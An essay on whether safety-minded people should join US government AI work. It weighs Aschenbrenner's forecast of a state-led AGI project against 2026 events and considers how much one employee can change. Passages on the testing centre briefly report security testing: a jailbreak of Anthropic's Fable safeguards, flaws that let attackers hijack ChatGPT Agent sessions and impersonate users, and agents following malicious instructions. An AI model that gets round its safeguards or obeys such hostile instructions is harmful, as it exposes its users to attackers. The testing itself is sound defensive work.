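# Whether safety-minded people should enter national security and government AI work

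## The forecast of a government AGI project and the career question it raised

Governments test, buy, regulate and weaponise artificial intelligence, and they compete with companies for people who understand it. Safety-minded people, who choose their work mainly to reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, disagree about whether to take government jobs. Some expect officials to make the most important decisions and want careful people involved. Others doubt that one employee can change a large bureaucracy, or fear that they would help build weapons and speed up a race with China. Most of the argument concerns the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

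The debate is mostly about two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do almost any intellectual work a skilled person can do, and superintelligence is far more capable than any human. Since September 2026, the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Commerce Department, now titles its general AI page *Super intelligence*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast sharpened the dispute over government jobs, used the word in its older, narrower sense.

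Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their makers, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. He then founded an investment firm built around the expectation of AGI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Kannegieter (2024) called book-sized in *AI Timelines and National Security*. In one chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government will lead the final stage of AGI development. He defended this prediction at length in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast timed to the essays' release.

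### What he predicted

Aschenbrenner expected that by 2025 or 2026 AI would earn the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would start to take over software engineering and other office work. He thought Washington would react as it had to covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody in power took the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. With AI, the trigger might be a system that helps a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs.

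In this forecast, the mood in Washington turns "somber" around 2026 or 2027, and officials begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. By "late 26/27/28" the effort he calls The Project is under way. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power. The leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. AI then automates AI research, a decade of progress takes about a year, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

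He did not expect the government to do this smoothly. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. American officials then spent months ignoring a British finding of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December.

He also did not expect literal nationalisation, with lab researchers on the military payroll, though he allowed that it might happen. He compared the arrangement he expected to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with a joint venture or defence contracts tying cloud companies, labs and government together. He offered Patel a second model, Operation Warp Speed, the covid vaccine programme in which the government made large advance purchase commitments and companies did the work.

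This breadth makes the forecast more likely to come true than a prediction that the government will simply take over the labs. It also matters to someone choosing a job, because under the Lockheed model most of the people who build AGI would still work for companies, while government staff would act as customers, inspectors and security officers.

### Why he thought the labs could not do it alone

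Aschenbrenner gave four reasons, and thought espionage might be sufficient on its own. A lab's most valuable possessions are its algorithmic secrets and its model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the system. He told Patel that a company could protect itself against ordinary industrial spying, as trading firms do, but he did not think it could hold off a full effort by China's Ministry of State Security. That would take intensive vetting and monitoring of staff, sealed workrooms, computers with no outside connection and guards around the data centres. When Patel asked why the government should be expected to succeed, Aschenbrenner answered that nobody else does this kind of work. His answer supports involving the government more strongly than it supports expecting the secrets to stay safe.

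Aschenbrenner also worried that, because superintelligence would be a weapon, a company chief with sole control of it might be able to overthrow the government. Democracies put elected governments in charge of armies, and he wanted the same laws, courts and norms to govern superintelligence, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. American checks and balances have lasted for more than two centuries, while OpenAI's unusual governance, he pointed out, failed its first test in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. Patel replied that a president with the same system could do the same damage. His objection bears on the harm that someone might do by joining a government project.

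The argument about safety rests on an imagined crisis. AI systems are improving their successors, and some measurements of whether the next one will behave are ambiguous. A three-month delay would help, but then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Competing startups would be unlikely to wait. Under what researchers call race dynamics, rivals move faster and take less care because each fears that the other will get ahead. He thought regulation would move too slowly to help in such a crisis. He proposed instead that a single Western project train the most advanced models, so that it could "spend some of our lead" on caution. He admitted that he was "not confident" that a government project would be competent at this, but he thought the startups' chances were worse.

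Aschenbrenner's last reason was the danger of war. If the United States and China were only months apart, either could gain a decisive advantage by breaking an agreement, and the side that was behind might attack the other's data centres. *Situational Awareness* therefore proposes two rings of allies. The inner ring is modelled on the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work. The outer ring is modelled on Atoms for Peace and would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects to build it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he would also offer China a deal once the democracies' lead was plain to both sides. Governments would have to negotiate these agreements because companies cannot make or enforce them.

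Much of the case for The Project depends on how fast AI develops. Aschenbrenner conceded that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly, and that there would have been more room for private development in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival. Patel partly agreed with him about the case where AI takes over AI research and capabilities leap within a year, but still preferred private companies in slower cases. Someone who expects gradual progress can therefore accept Aschenbrenner's claims about spies and still see little need for The Project.

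Whether The Project is needed is a separate question from whether it will happen. Aschenbrenner writes twice in the chapter that he is mainly predicting that the government will step in, whether or not anyone likes it. He also argues that this is the least bad option, "the only sane one" of those available, though he told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about it. Commentators tend to run the two claims together. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, fairly describes him as both calling for and expecting a new Manhattan Project. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, says he calls for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, which is too strong for a plan modelled on defence contracting. The distinction matters for careers because a person may think The Project is a bad idea and still want to work inside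 it if it is coming.

### From a forecast to a career

Aschenbrenner says much less about what individuals should do. He calls the competence of the eventual project perhaps the most important open question, and complains that almost no one has worked on how to organise it. Others have since begun that work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct government control, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) resulted from a year's work on the problem.

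Aschenbrenner writes that those who "get the call" will have a duty to serve. In "Parting Thoughts", the closing chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he warns that "no crack team" is coming and that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is about to happen. He hopes that some will feel "a solemn call to duty". In the interview with Patel, he told lab employees that they have enormous power over how AI develops, but that this power is "depreciating" because AI will automate their work and politicians and generals will take over the decisions.

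Readers who take the forecast as general advice to join the government now are drawing their own inference. The call he imagines comes later, and The Project's core team consists of AGI researchers, whom a government would presumably recruit from the labs. He told Patel that people would not sign up yet because the idea would seem crazy to them. The remark about depreciating power could also support staying at a lab while the power lasts.

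The career question is older than the forecast. In January 2019 the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Working in US AI policy*, which urged a significant number of people to build expertise for such work. 80,000 Hours based the advice on conversations with officials, congressional staff and AI researchers, and on the premise that the US government would probably be a key actor, "directly or indirectly", which is milder than Aschenbrenner's premise. The article's 2023 revision still ranked a policy job at a leading AI lab above a similarly senior one in Washington.

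The jobs differ a great deal. The White House has about 2,000 staff, and its National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy help set priorities that the agencies carry out. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses the government's AI testing centre. The Defense Department, which President Trump renamed the Department of War in September 2025, buys and fields military AI. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency employ their own science advisers. The Energy Department's national laboratories run supercomputers and design nuclear weapons. Congress writes laws and budgets, and its committee staff do much of the detailed work. Contractors such as RAND do research for the agencies. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from November 2025, covers most of these employers and puts the White House, Commerce, Defense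 and Congress among the most promising.

Civilian AI testing is a different job from military or intelligence work. The Commerce Department's centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff measure what AI systems can do and probe them for misuse and loss of control. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one product, a test that helps agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. In November 2026 the centre asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI. Defense Department staff instead use AI to find patterns in satellite images, plan supply routes and make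 vehicles and aircraft autonomous.

The two overlap, since CAISI also evaluates adversaries' systems. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber chiefs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) confirmed in November that staff were reporting to the White House. Still, a person who refuses to work on weapons can agree to test a chatbot for dangerous chemistry without being inconsistent.

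Written out, the inference from the forecast to a career has three premises:

1. The state will take charge of the most advanced AI.
2. Insiders can change what the state does with it.
3. Joining does not do more harm than good.

Conclusion: safety-minded people should take these jobs.

The state "takes charge" in the sense that matters here if officials make binding decisions about the labs' security, releases or pace of development while people who enter government work today can still take part. It does not need to own the labs. A security clearance can take more than a year, so people who wait to apply until the state takes charge may arrive late, and those who enter long before then may already have left.

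The premise about insiders requires that a post carry influence and that the entrant use it differently from whoever would otherwise have had the job. Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same, reduces the difference one person makes. Influence can also depend on a policy window, a short period, often after a shock, when policy can change. Congress, for example, passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Aschenbrenner's own account offers support both for and against the idea that insiders have influence. In his closing chapter, a few people behind the scenes keep things from falling apart. But he also reminded Patel of the film *Oppenheimer*, in which the army ships the bomb away and the scientists who built it no longer control what happens to it.

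The premise about harm can hold even if joining does some harm, but the benefits must outweigh whatever the entrant adds to race dynamics, military uses of AI and securitisation (presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures outside normal politics). The comparison should also include the entrant's next-best job. 80,000 Hours had noted in 2019 that governments could help prevent or cause a race to the bottom on safety.

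How strong each premise must be depends on the job. CAISI tests AI systems whether or not The Project ever starts, so the case for working there requires only a modest version of the claim that the state will take charge. The case for joining a military AI office mainly to be in place when The Project begins requires nearly the full claim, and it faces stronger objections about harm.

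## Will the state take charge of advanced AI?

Before Aschenbrenner published his essays, people weighing government careers had argued about how much states would matter in AI. One sceptic thought governments would probably not become leading developers, because armies can buy AI weapons from contractors without mastering the technology, and a government that wants economic strength does better to back domestic AI companies than to build AI itself. The sceptic also suspected that people already keen on AI had added preventing war to their reasons for working on it without checking whether AI was a good place to start.

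The person who replied accepted that companies might go on funding and doing most of the research, but argued that governments would become much more active once serious security threats appeared, especially if AI systems began to fail in damaging ways. They added that only states can pass binding safety rules or sign treaties. Part of this argument assumes that AI turns out to be dangerous or destabilising. Governments are likely to act in that case, which is also when work on AI governance matters most. A safety-minded person who chooses this field has in effect already bet on that case. The reply does not cover when governments will act or through which office.

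### The argument from precedent

Aschenbrenner's forecast is more specific, and he supports it with two precedents. After a slow start, the government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its height. On 13 March 2020 President Trump declared a national emergency over covid, and two weeks later he signed a relief law worth about $2 trillion. Washington can clearly move from neglect to vast spending once officials take a threat seriously. But Aschenbrenner chose these two cases because the government responded this way, so it is harder to tell from them how often it does.

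The precedents also point to different roles for the government. The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants, though companies such as DuPont built and ran some of them. During the covid pandemic, it mostly sent money to households and businesses.

People working on AI policy in Washington had told Patel that nationalisation was very hard, that nobody had done it for a long time and that legal procedure limited what the government could take. But when he asked about superintelligence in particular, they guessed that the government would nationalise it. Aschenbrenner said this summed up his own view. A guess by a few unnamed people is weak evidence, but it shows how much the answer depends on what kind of technology people have in mind.

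### Why the state might remain a customer

One objection accepts Aschenbrenner's claims about AI's capabilities and military importance but denies that they imply a government project. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private companies spread its use and still generate much of it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet are also essential to armies, and the state is only one of many customers for them. Computing and the internet were not purely private developments, however, since military money paid for much early computing and for the internet's forerunner. Governments keep their military advantage by guarding the last few steps of production, such as the design of a bomber's engines, and leave the rest of the supply chain open.

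On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception because the state oversaw an unusually large share of the work from start to finish. Whether AGI will resemble them depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a weapon. If a model is a general input, like electricity, an agency can rent it and combine it with secret data and tools that it already knows how to protect. But renting is not enough if the model is dangerous without further work, because others can rent it too.

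Events in 2026 count partly against the comparison with electricity. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its skill at hacking. Fable, the version for general use, had the same underlying capabilities with more safeguards, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Such a model poses a security problem even without secret government tools, so officials have a reason to control who can use it, but they can do that without running the company.

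Patel's own objections were about competence. He said at least three rival teams would be training models with different code and methods when they merged, and asked who would decide between them. He doubted that combining such complicated operations would speed America up against China. Aschenbrenner replied that Google's merger of its Brain team with DeepMind had been messy but fine. Patel answered that both teams already belonged to one company and had merged at a much earlier stage. Patel also thought the government had handled covid terribly apart from Operation Warp Speed, which worked because companies led it. Aschenbrenner replied that companies would play the leading role in The Project too.

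This reply makes the forecast easier to defend but harder to test. If The Project can consist of several companies working under large contracts, Patel's worry about merging them is much weaker, but so is the prediction that they will merge. His worry is also a better reason to think a merger would be unwise than to think it won't happen, since frightened governments sometimes attempt things that work badly.

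*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research group Forethought, rejects the claim that the West will inevitably centralise development of the most advanced models in one project. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. A leading lab might pull decisively ahead by automating its own research, but Forethought suggests that governments could prevent this, for example by making the lab sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. Forethought thinks heavy government involvement is very likely, but that it can take the form of contracts and partnerships with several companies.

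The suggestion about selling weights depends on officials imposing such a rule in time, so it shows that centralisation is avoidable but not that it is unlikely. Forethought also concedes that it is not very close to the government and that the question may become clearer with time.

### What the government had done by December 2026

The government could buy a company's models, test them, veto their release, direct its researchers, or own the whole enterprise. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would direct a single core team of researchers in what he calls The Project, but he did not predict that it would own the enterprise.

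In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The details were closer to Operation Warp Speed, with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. *America's Superintelligence Project*, Gladstone AI's April 2025 study of how to secure such an effort, concluded that existing American data centres were vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage. The finding supports Aschenbrenner's doubts about the labs' security, but it is also a problem for the government project he proposes, which would probably have to start in the same data centres if it were launched in a hurry.

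Neither document committed the government to anything, and the labs remain separate private companies. By July 2026 Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing and was competing with OpenAI to list first, according to Bove. The state is also a large customer. OpenAI has a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, while Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

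**Testing.** On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on "covered frontier models", roughly the most capable general-purpose systems. It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A clause in the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped him.

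The administration finished the details of its framework for testing AI models in August and kept them secret. On 7 August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a confidential process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relied on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September, as did *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) on 13 October. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

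On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described them as voluntary. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

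Officials and company leaders met on 3 December to set deadlines for four of the goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relayed a description of the Accord as "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Because the companies will hire the auditors themselves, the Accord adds little to the state's power.

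**Veto.** The government used much more force against Fable. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, three days after Fable's launch (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's own account of a dispute in which it had a great deal to lose. It also reported that the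 US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so cooperating with government testers had not protected it from the directive.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. By then OpenAI had limited access to its GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations that officials had vetted, at the government's request. OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process as a "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

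*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that no company can treat a government request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. Conner, who also wrote the October article on the unpublished framework, works for a think tank hostile to the administration. But VandeHei (2026), who thought officials were being "smart" and "proactive", gave a similar description in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He described something like a secret regulatory regime, in which the administration had rejected or pulled back several unnamed models.

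The government's clearest attempt to direct research concerns cryptography. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reported that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

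On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they saw no immediate threat and that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected. They announced no pause in such work, and VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed to one. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Reuters reported a day later that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped it. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) adds, also from Reuters, that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's had almost stopped in November.

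The NSA is now considering formal rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit what commercial users can do with AI in this field, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency would also see important findings first. So far it has made a request about one branch of mathematics, which is far less control than running a lab. Still, companies appear to have stopped a line of research at its request.

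### Scoring the forecast

No labs have merged, no core team has moved to a secure site, and Congress has not provided trillions of dollars. But the period in which Aschenbrenner expected The Project to start has only just begun, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

The stage before it, in which Washington becomes alarmed in 2026 or 2027, has arrived on time. Hacking and code-breaking caused the alarm, rather than the bioweapon or Chinese infiltration of the labs that he had suggested. He also told Patel that intelligence agencies would "at the very least" have to run the labs' security, but according to VandeHei, the labs still secure and police themselves.

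Patel described an arrangement he would prefer to The Project. Companies would talk to the president's national security adviser before starting the next big training cluster, several would keep competing, and the government would help with security. So far 2026 looks more like this, except that officials have mostly stepped in around a model's release rather than before its training. But the same events could be the first steps towards The Project, so they are weak evidence for either prediction over the other. A merger of the companies would be stronger evidence for The Project. Clearance rules that spread from cryptography to all advanced AI research would also point that way, though less strongly.

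The older sceptical view, that governments would mainly buy AI from contractors, has held up worst. It doesn't explain how a government could order a supplier to switch off its product for everyone else, since a customer has no such power.

### How much state control the career argument needs

Officials already make binding decisions about some AI releases, and for someone choosing a job, this is the kind of state control that matters. The state has also begun to influence the pace of one kind of research. It has done both without bringing the labs into a single project. If five labs remain independent but each needs the government's consent to launch a model, the officials who advise on that consent have a good deal of power over safety.

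People at Commerce, the NSA and the White House do much of the work. Since the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily criticise it, which strengthens the case for working inside government.

The same record gives reasons for caution about a long career plan. The testing framework and the Accord are voluntary, and no new statute supports them. A president can impose controls within an afternoon but can also drop them, and a later administration may reject the system. Someone who joins mainly to help direct The Project is still betting on an event that has not happened. A model tester or a cryptographer could already do useful work, as long as officials take the results seriously.

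## How much can one employee change from inside government?

Officials now control some AI releases, but most government employees, such as model testers at the Commerce Department or aides to congressional committees, have no such authority. Their work matters if it changes a superior's decision or directly makes an AI system safer.

80,000 Hours' career review *AI policy in the US government* argues that even fairly junior staff can make a big difference, because politicians don't have time to master every subject and rely on experts they trust. Getting the details of a policy right is also often harder than thinking of it. Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018, but they mainly dealt with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022, driven by illegally made fentanyl. An AI law could go wrong in the same way if nobody who drafts it understands where the technology is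 heading.

People already in government can also act when a policy window opens. 80,000 Hours notes in its guide to US AI policy jobs that long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers almost overnight when Covid hit. Sometimes a short stay is enough to shape policy. Dean Ball joined the White House science office in spring 2025, drafted much of the administration's AI Action Plan and left after about four months.

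These examples show that experts can get access, but not that they improve decisions. The government had biosecurity specialists to advise it, yet Patel thought it had handled covid terribly. 80,000 Hours does not estimate how often a junior employee's advice changes a decision.

The 80,000 Hours review acknowledges several drawbacks. Many jobs are partisan, and a past donation can be enough to tie someone to one party. Career civil servants keep their posts when the presidency changes hands, but they usually take a long time to reach a senior role, so 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job. This advice is hard to reconcile with its claim about junior staff. The claim fits Congress better, where a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. Long hours, low job security and high turnover also make burnout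 common.

80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in government than in most other AI governance work. An employee might tie AI safety to one political camp, or help create the false impression that officials have AI risks under control. A bad government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report.

This concern about harm may explain why the career review is less enthusiastic about the Defense Department than the older November 2025 guide, which put it among the most promising employers. The review also lists the department, but with the caveat that 80,000 Hours hasn't recommended many roles there because of the "significant potential for harm". The guide ranks institutions mainly by how much power they have over AI, so "impactful" there doesn't mean "beneficial". A department that spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024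 will rank high whether its influence is good or bad.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. Suppose an office has a 40% chance, over four years, of making a decision that matters for catastrophic risk. The entrant has a 50% chance of still being there when the decision comes, and a 30% chance of being heard. If superiors do listen, a good decision is ten percentage points more likely than it would have been with whoever else would have got the job. Multiplying these gives

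0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006

or a 0.6% chance that hiring this person turns a bad decision into a good one. That is about 1 in 170. The table varies the assumptions, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Job | Office decides | Still there | Heard | Improvement over replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government post | 40% | 50% | 30% | 10 points | 0.6% |
| Same post, short tenure | 40% | 10% | 30% | 10 points | 0.12% |
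| Same post, strong runner-up | 40% | 50% | 30% | 2 points | 0.12% |
| Same post, runner-up indifferent to safety | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30 points | 1.8% |
| Think tank | 90% | 80% | 6% | 10 points | 0.43% |

A think-tank researcher can take an argument to whichever office makes the decision, and doesn't have to leave when the president does. But think tanks are further from decision-makers, and 80,000 Hours describes their impact as sporadic and hard to predict. With these numbers, the government post is better only if the entrant has more than a 36% chance of still holding it at the crucial moment.

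How much an employee changes depends as much on who would otherwise have been hired as on how long the employee stays. The headline of the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests that competition for some routes into policy is fierce, although it doesn't show how good the best rejected applicants were. If the runner-up is just as careful and able, the employee changes little by taking the post, though the runner-up is then free to do something useful elsewhere. Someone with a rare skill, such as testing whether a model can break into a computer network, may be much harder to replace.

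A 0.6% chance of improving a decision about a catastrophe could still be worth several years of a career. But an entrant who gives bad advice could make the decision worse. The entrant may also be less likely to have a say in important decisions, because the crisis that makes a decision important can lead the White House to take it away from the entrant's office.

### What happened at the testing centre

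The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is the best recent case because much of its work is what a safety-minded person would want the government to do. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, wrote when she announced her departure in February 2025 that no other group in the US government could match its expertise (Fortune, 2025). That June the Trump administration took "safety" out of the centre's name, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

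In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns to run the centre. Burns had worked at Anthropic and, before that, on the same OpenAI team as Aschenbrenner, so he closely fit the model of a safety-minded expert entering government. He was out within days. According to a Washington Post account relayed by MeriTalk, this was because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his departure to his ties to the company, which was then in its dispute with the Pentagon. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official told her only that it had decided to move in a different direction. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of the same experience at a leading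 lab that qualified him for it.

His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, so his departure may not reflect a policy dispute. The director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head by November.

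In June, between the two departures, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's executive order on frontier models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Staff were expected to keep testing models internally. But the order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, work that some officials thought CAISI already did.

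The White House had become involved earlier, around April, when Lutnick invited its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to an account Reuters relayed in October. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement under which staff now report to the White House is informal. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

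A tester who reports to the White House may be more likely to be heard, but outsiders may no longer be able to check whether anyone acted on the findings. A published report can persuade companies, Congress and other governments even if the president's advisers ignore it, while a confidential report has an effect only if those advisers act on it.

The staff still achieved results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek published the same month, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely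 to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested.

The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits CAISI with earning the trust of leading labs and exposing weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote it in June to ask Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish where possible. It is a supporter's letter and does not show that the evaluations changed a government decision. The ChatGPT Agent case is better evidence of what individual staff can do, because they found a fault and the company repaired it without anyone in the White House having to agree.

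### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute also had "safety" in its name until February 2025, so we can infer little from the name change in Washington alone. Funding is a larger difference. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to the Associated Press. By late 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models. It published its findings in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests.

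Its staff have also had a route to the top of government. In 2025 Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, took on the additional role of AI adviser to the prime minister. She had previously worked at OpenAI and helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group focused on the risks of advanced AI.

The same tester could therefore expect more colleagues and more public work in London than in Washington. But the British institute, like the American centre, depends on companies being willing to give it access, and most of the companies that matter are American. The British government has far less power over Anthropic than the Commerce Department showed in June 2026. A tester in London is more likely to produce and publish good tests, while one in Washington may have a smaller chance of affecting a much larger decision.

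### Openings in Congress

The centre's own employees cannot fix some of its problems. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make it a permanent unit of NIST, and FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year. That is ten times its present budget. A congressional aide who helped pass such a law, one that included a right to publish, might do more for AI testing than another tester.

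The November 2026 elections have made this route more attractive, at least for Democrats. They won both houses and take control in January 2027, when they will choose the committee chairs and hire most of the committee staff. Many staff jobs in Congress require only a bachelor's degree. A new AI safety caucus can help members find allies, but caucuses are informal groups with no power to advance a bill. A new law would normally still need Trump's signature, and a Democratic aide might later struggle to get a political post in a Republican administration.

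### What the atomic scientists could and could not change

The Manhattan Project is often used to judge whether experts can steer a government, and the physicist Leo Szilard's experience offers evidence both for and against. In 1939 he helped draft Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. The next year Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly did. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it would not work, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead.

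Aschenbrenner uses the graphite story to show how much a single secret can matter. Historians are less sure that the secret changed the outcome, since German officials also thought that purifying graphite would cost too much. The effect of Einstein's letter is also uncertain, since Washington acted on it slowly and British scientists were soon making the same case. Szilard was early and right, but others might have persuaded the United States to act not much later.

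Szilard had these successes while he held no government job. By 1945 he was working inside the project, at its Chicago laboratory, and had far less influence. That June a committee there under James Franck, which included Szilard, proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries before any use against Japan, and warned of a nuclear arms race. But four scientists with better access, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, advised the war secretary's committee that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July Szilard gathered about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it back until August, and Truman probably never saw it.

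Being inside or outside government does not fully explain how much influence Szilard had. In 1939 he brought officials a warning they had not heard, about a weapon they had every reason to want before Germany got it. In 1945 he was asking them to hold back a weapon they had already paid for, and other experts advising them disagreed with him. The scientists did better after the war. They lobbied against a bill that many of them thought would leave the army too much control, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. One of the groups they founded for this work became the Federation of American Scientists, which now runs the AI safety fellowships.

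Patel drew a different lesson from this history. He told Aschenbrenner that many of the Manhattan Project's scientists came to regret taking part, and he thought this was a reason for caution about a government project to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner replied that their regret came from the technology, not the project, and that AI would have its destructive power whoever built it.

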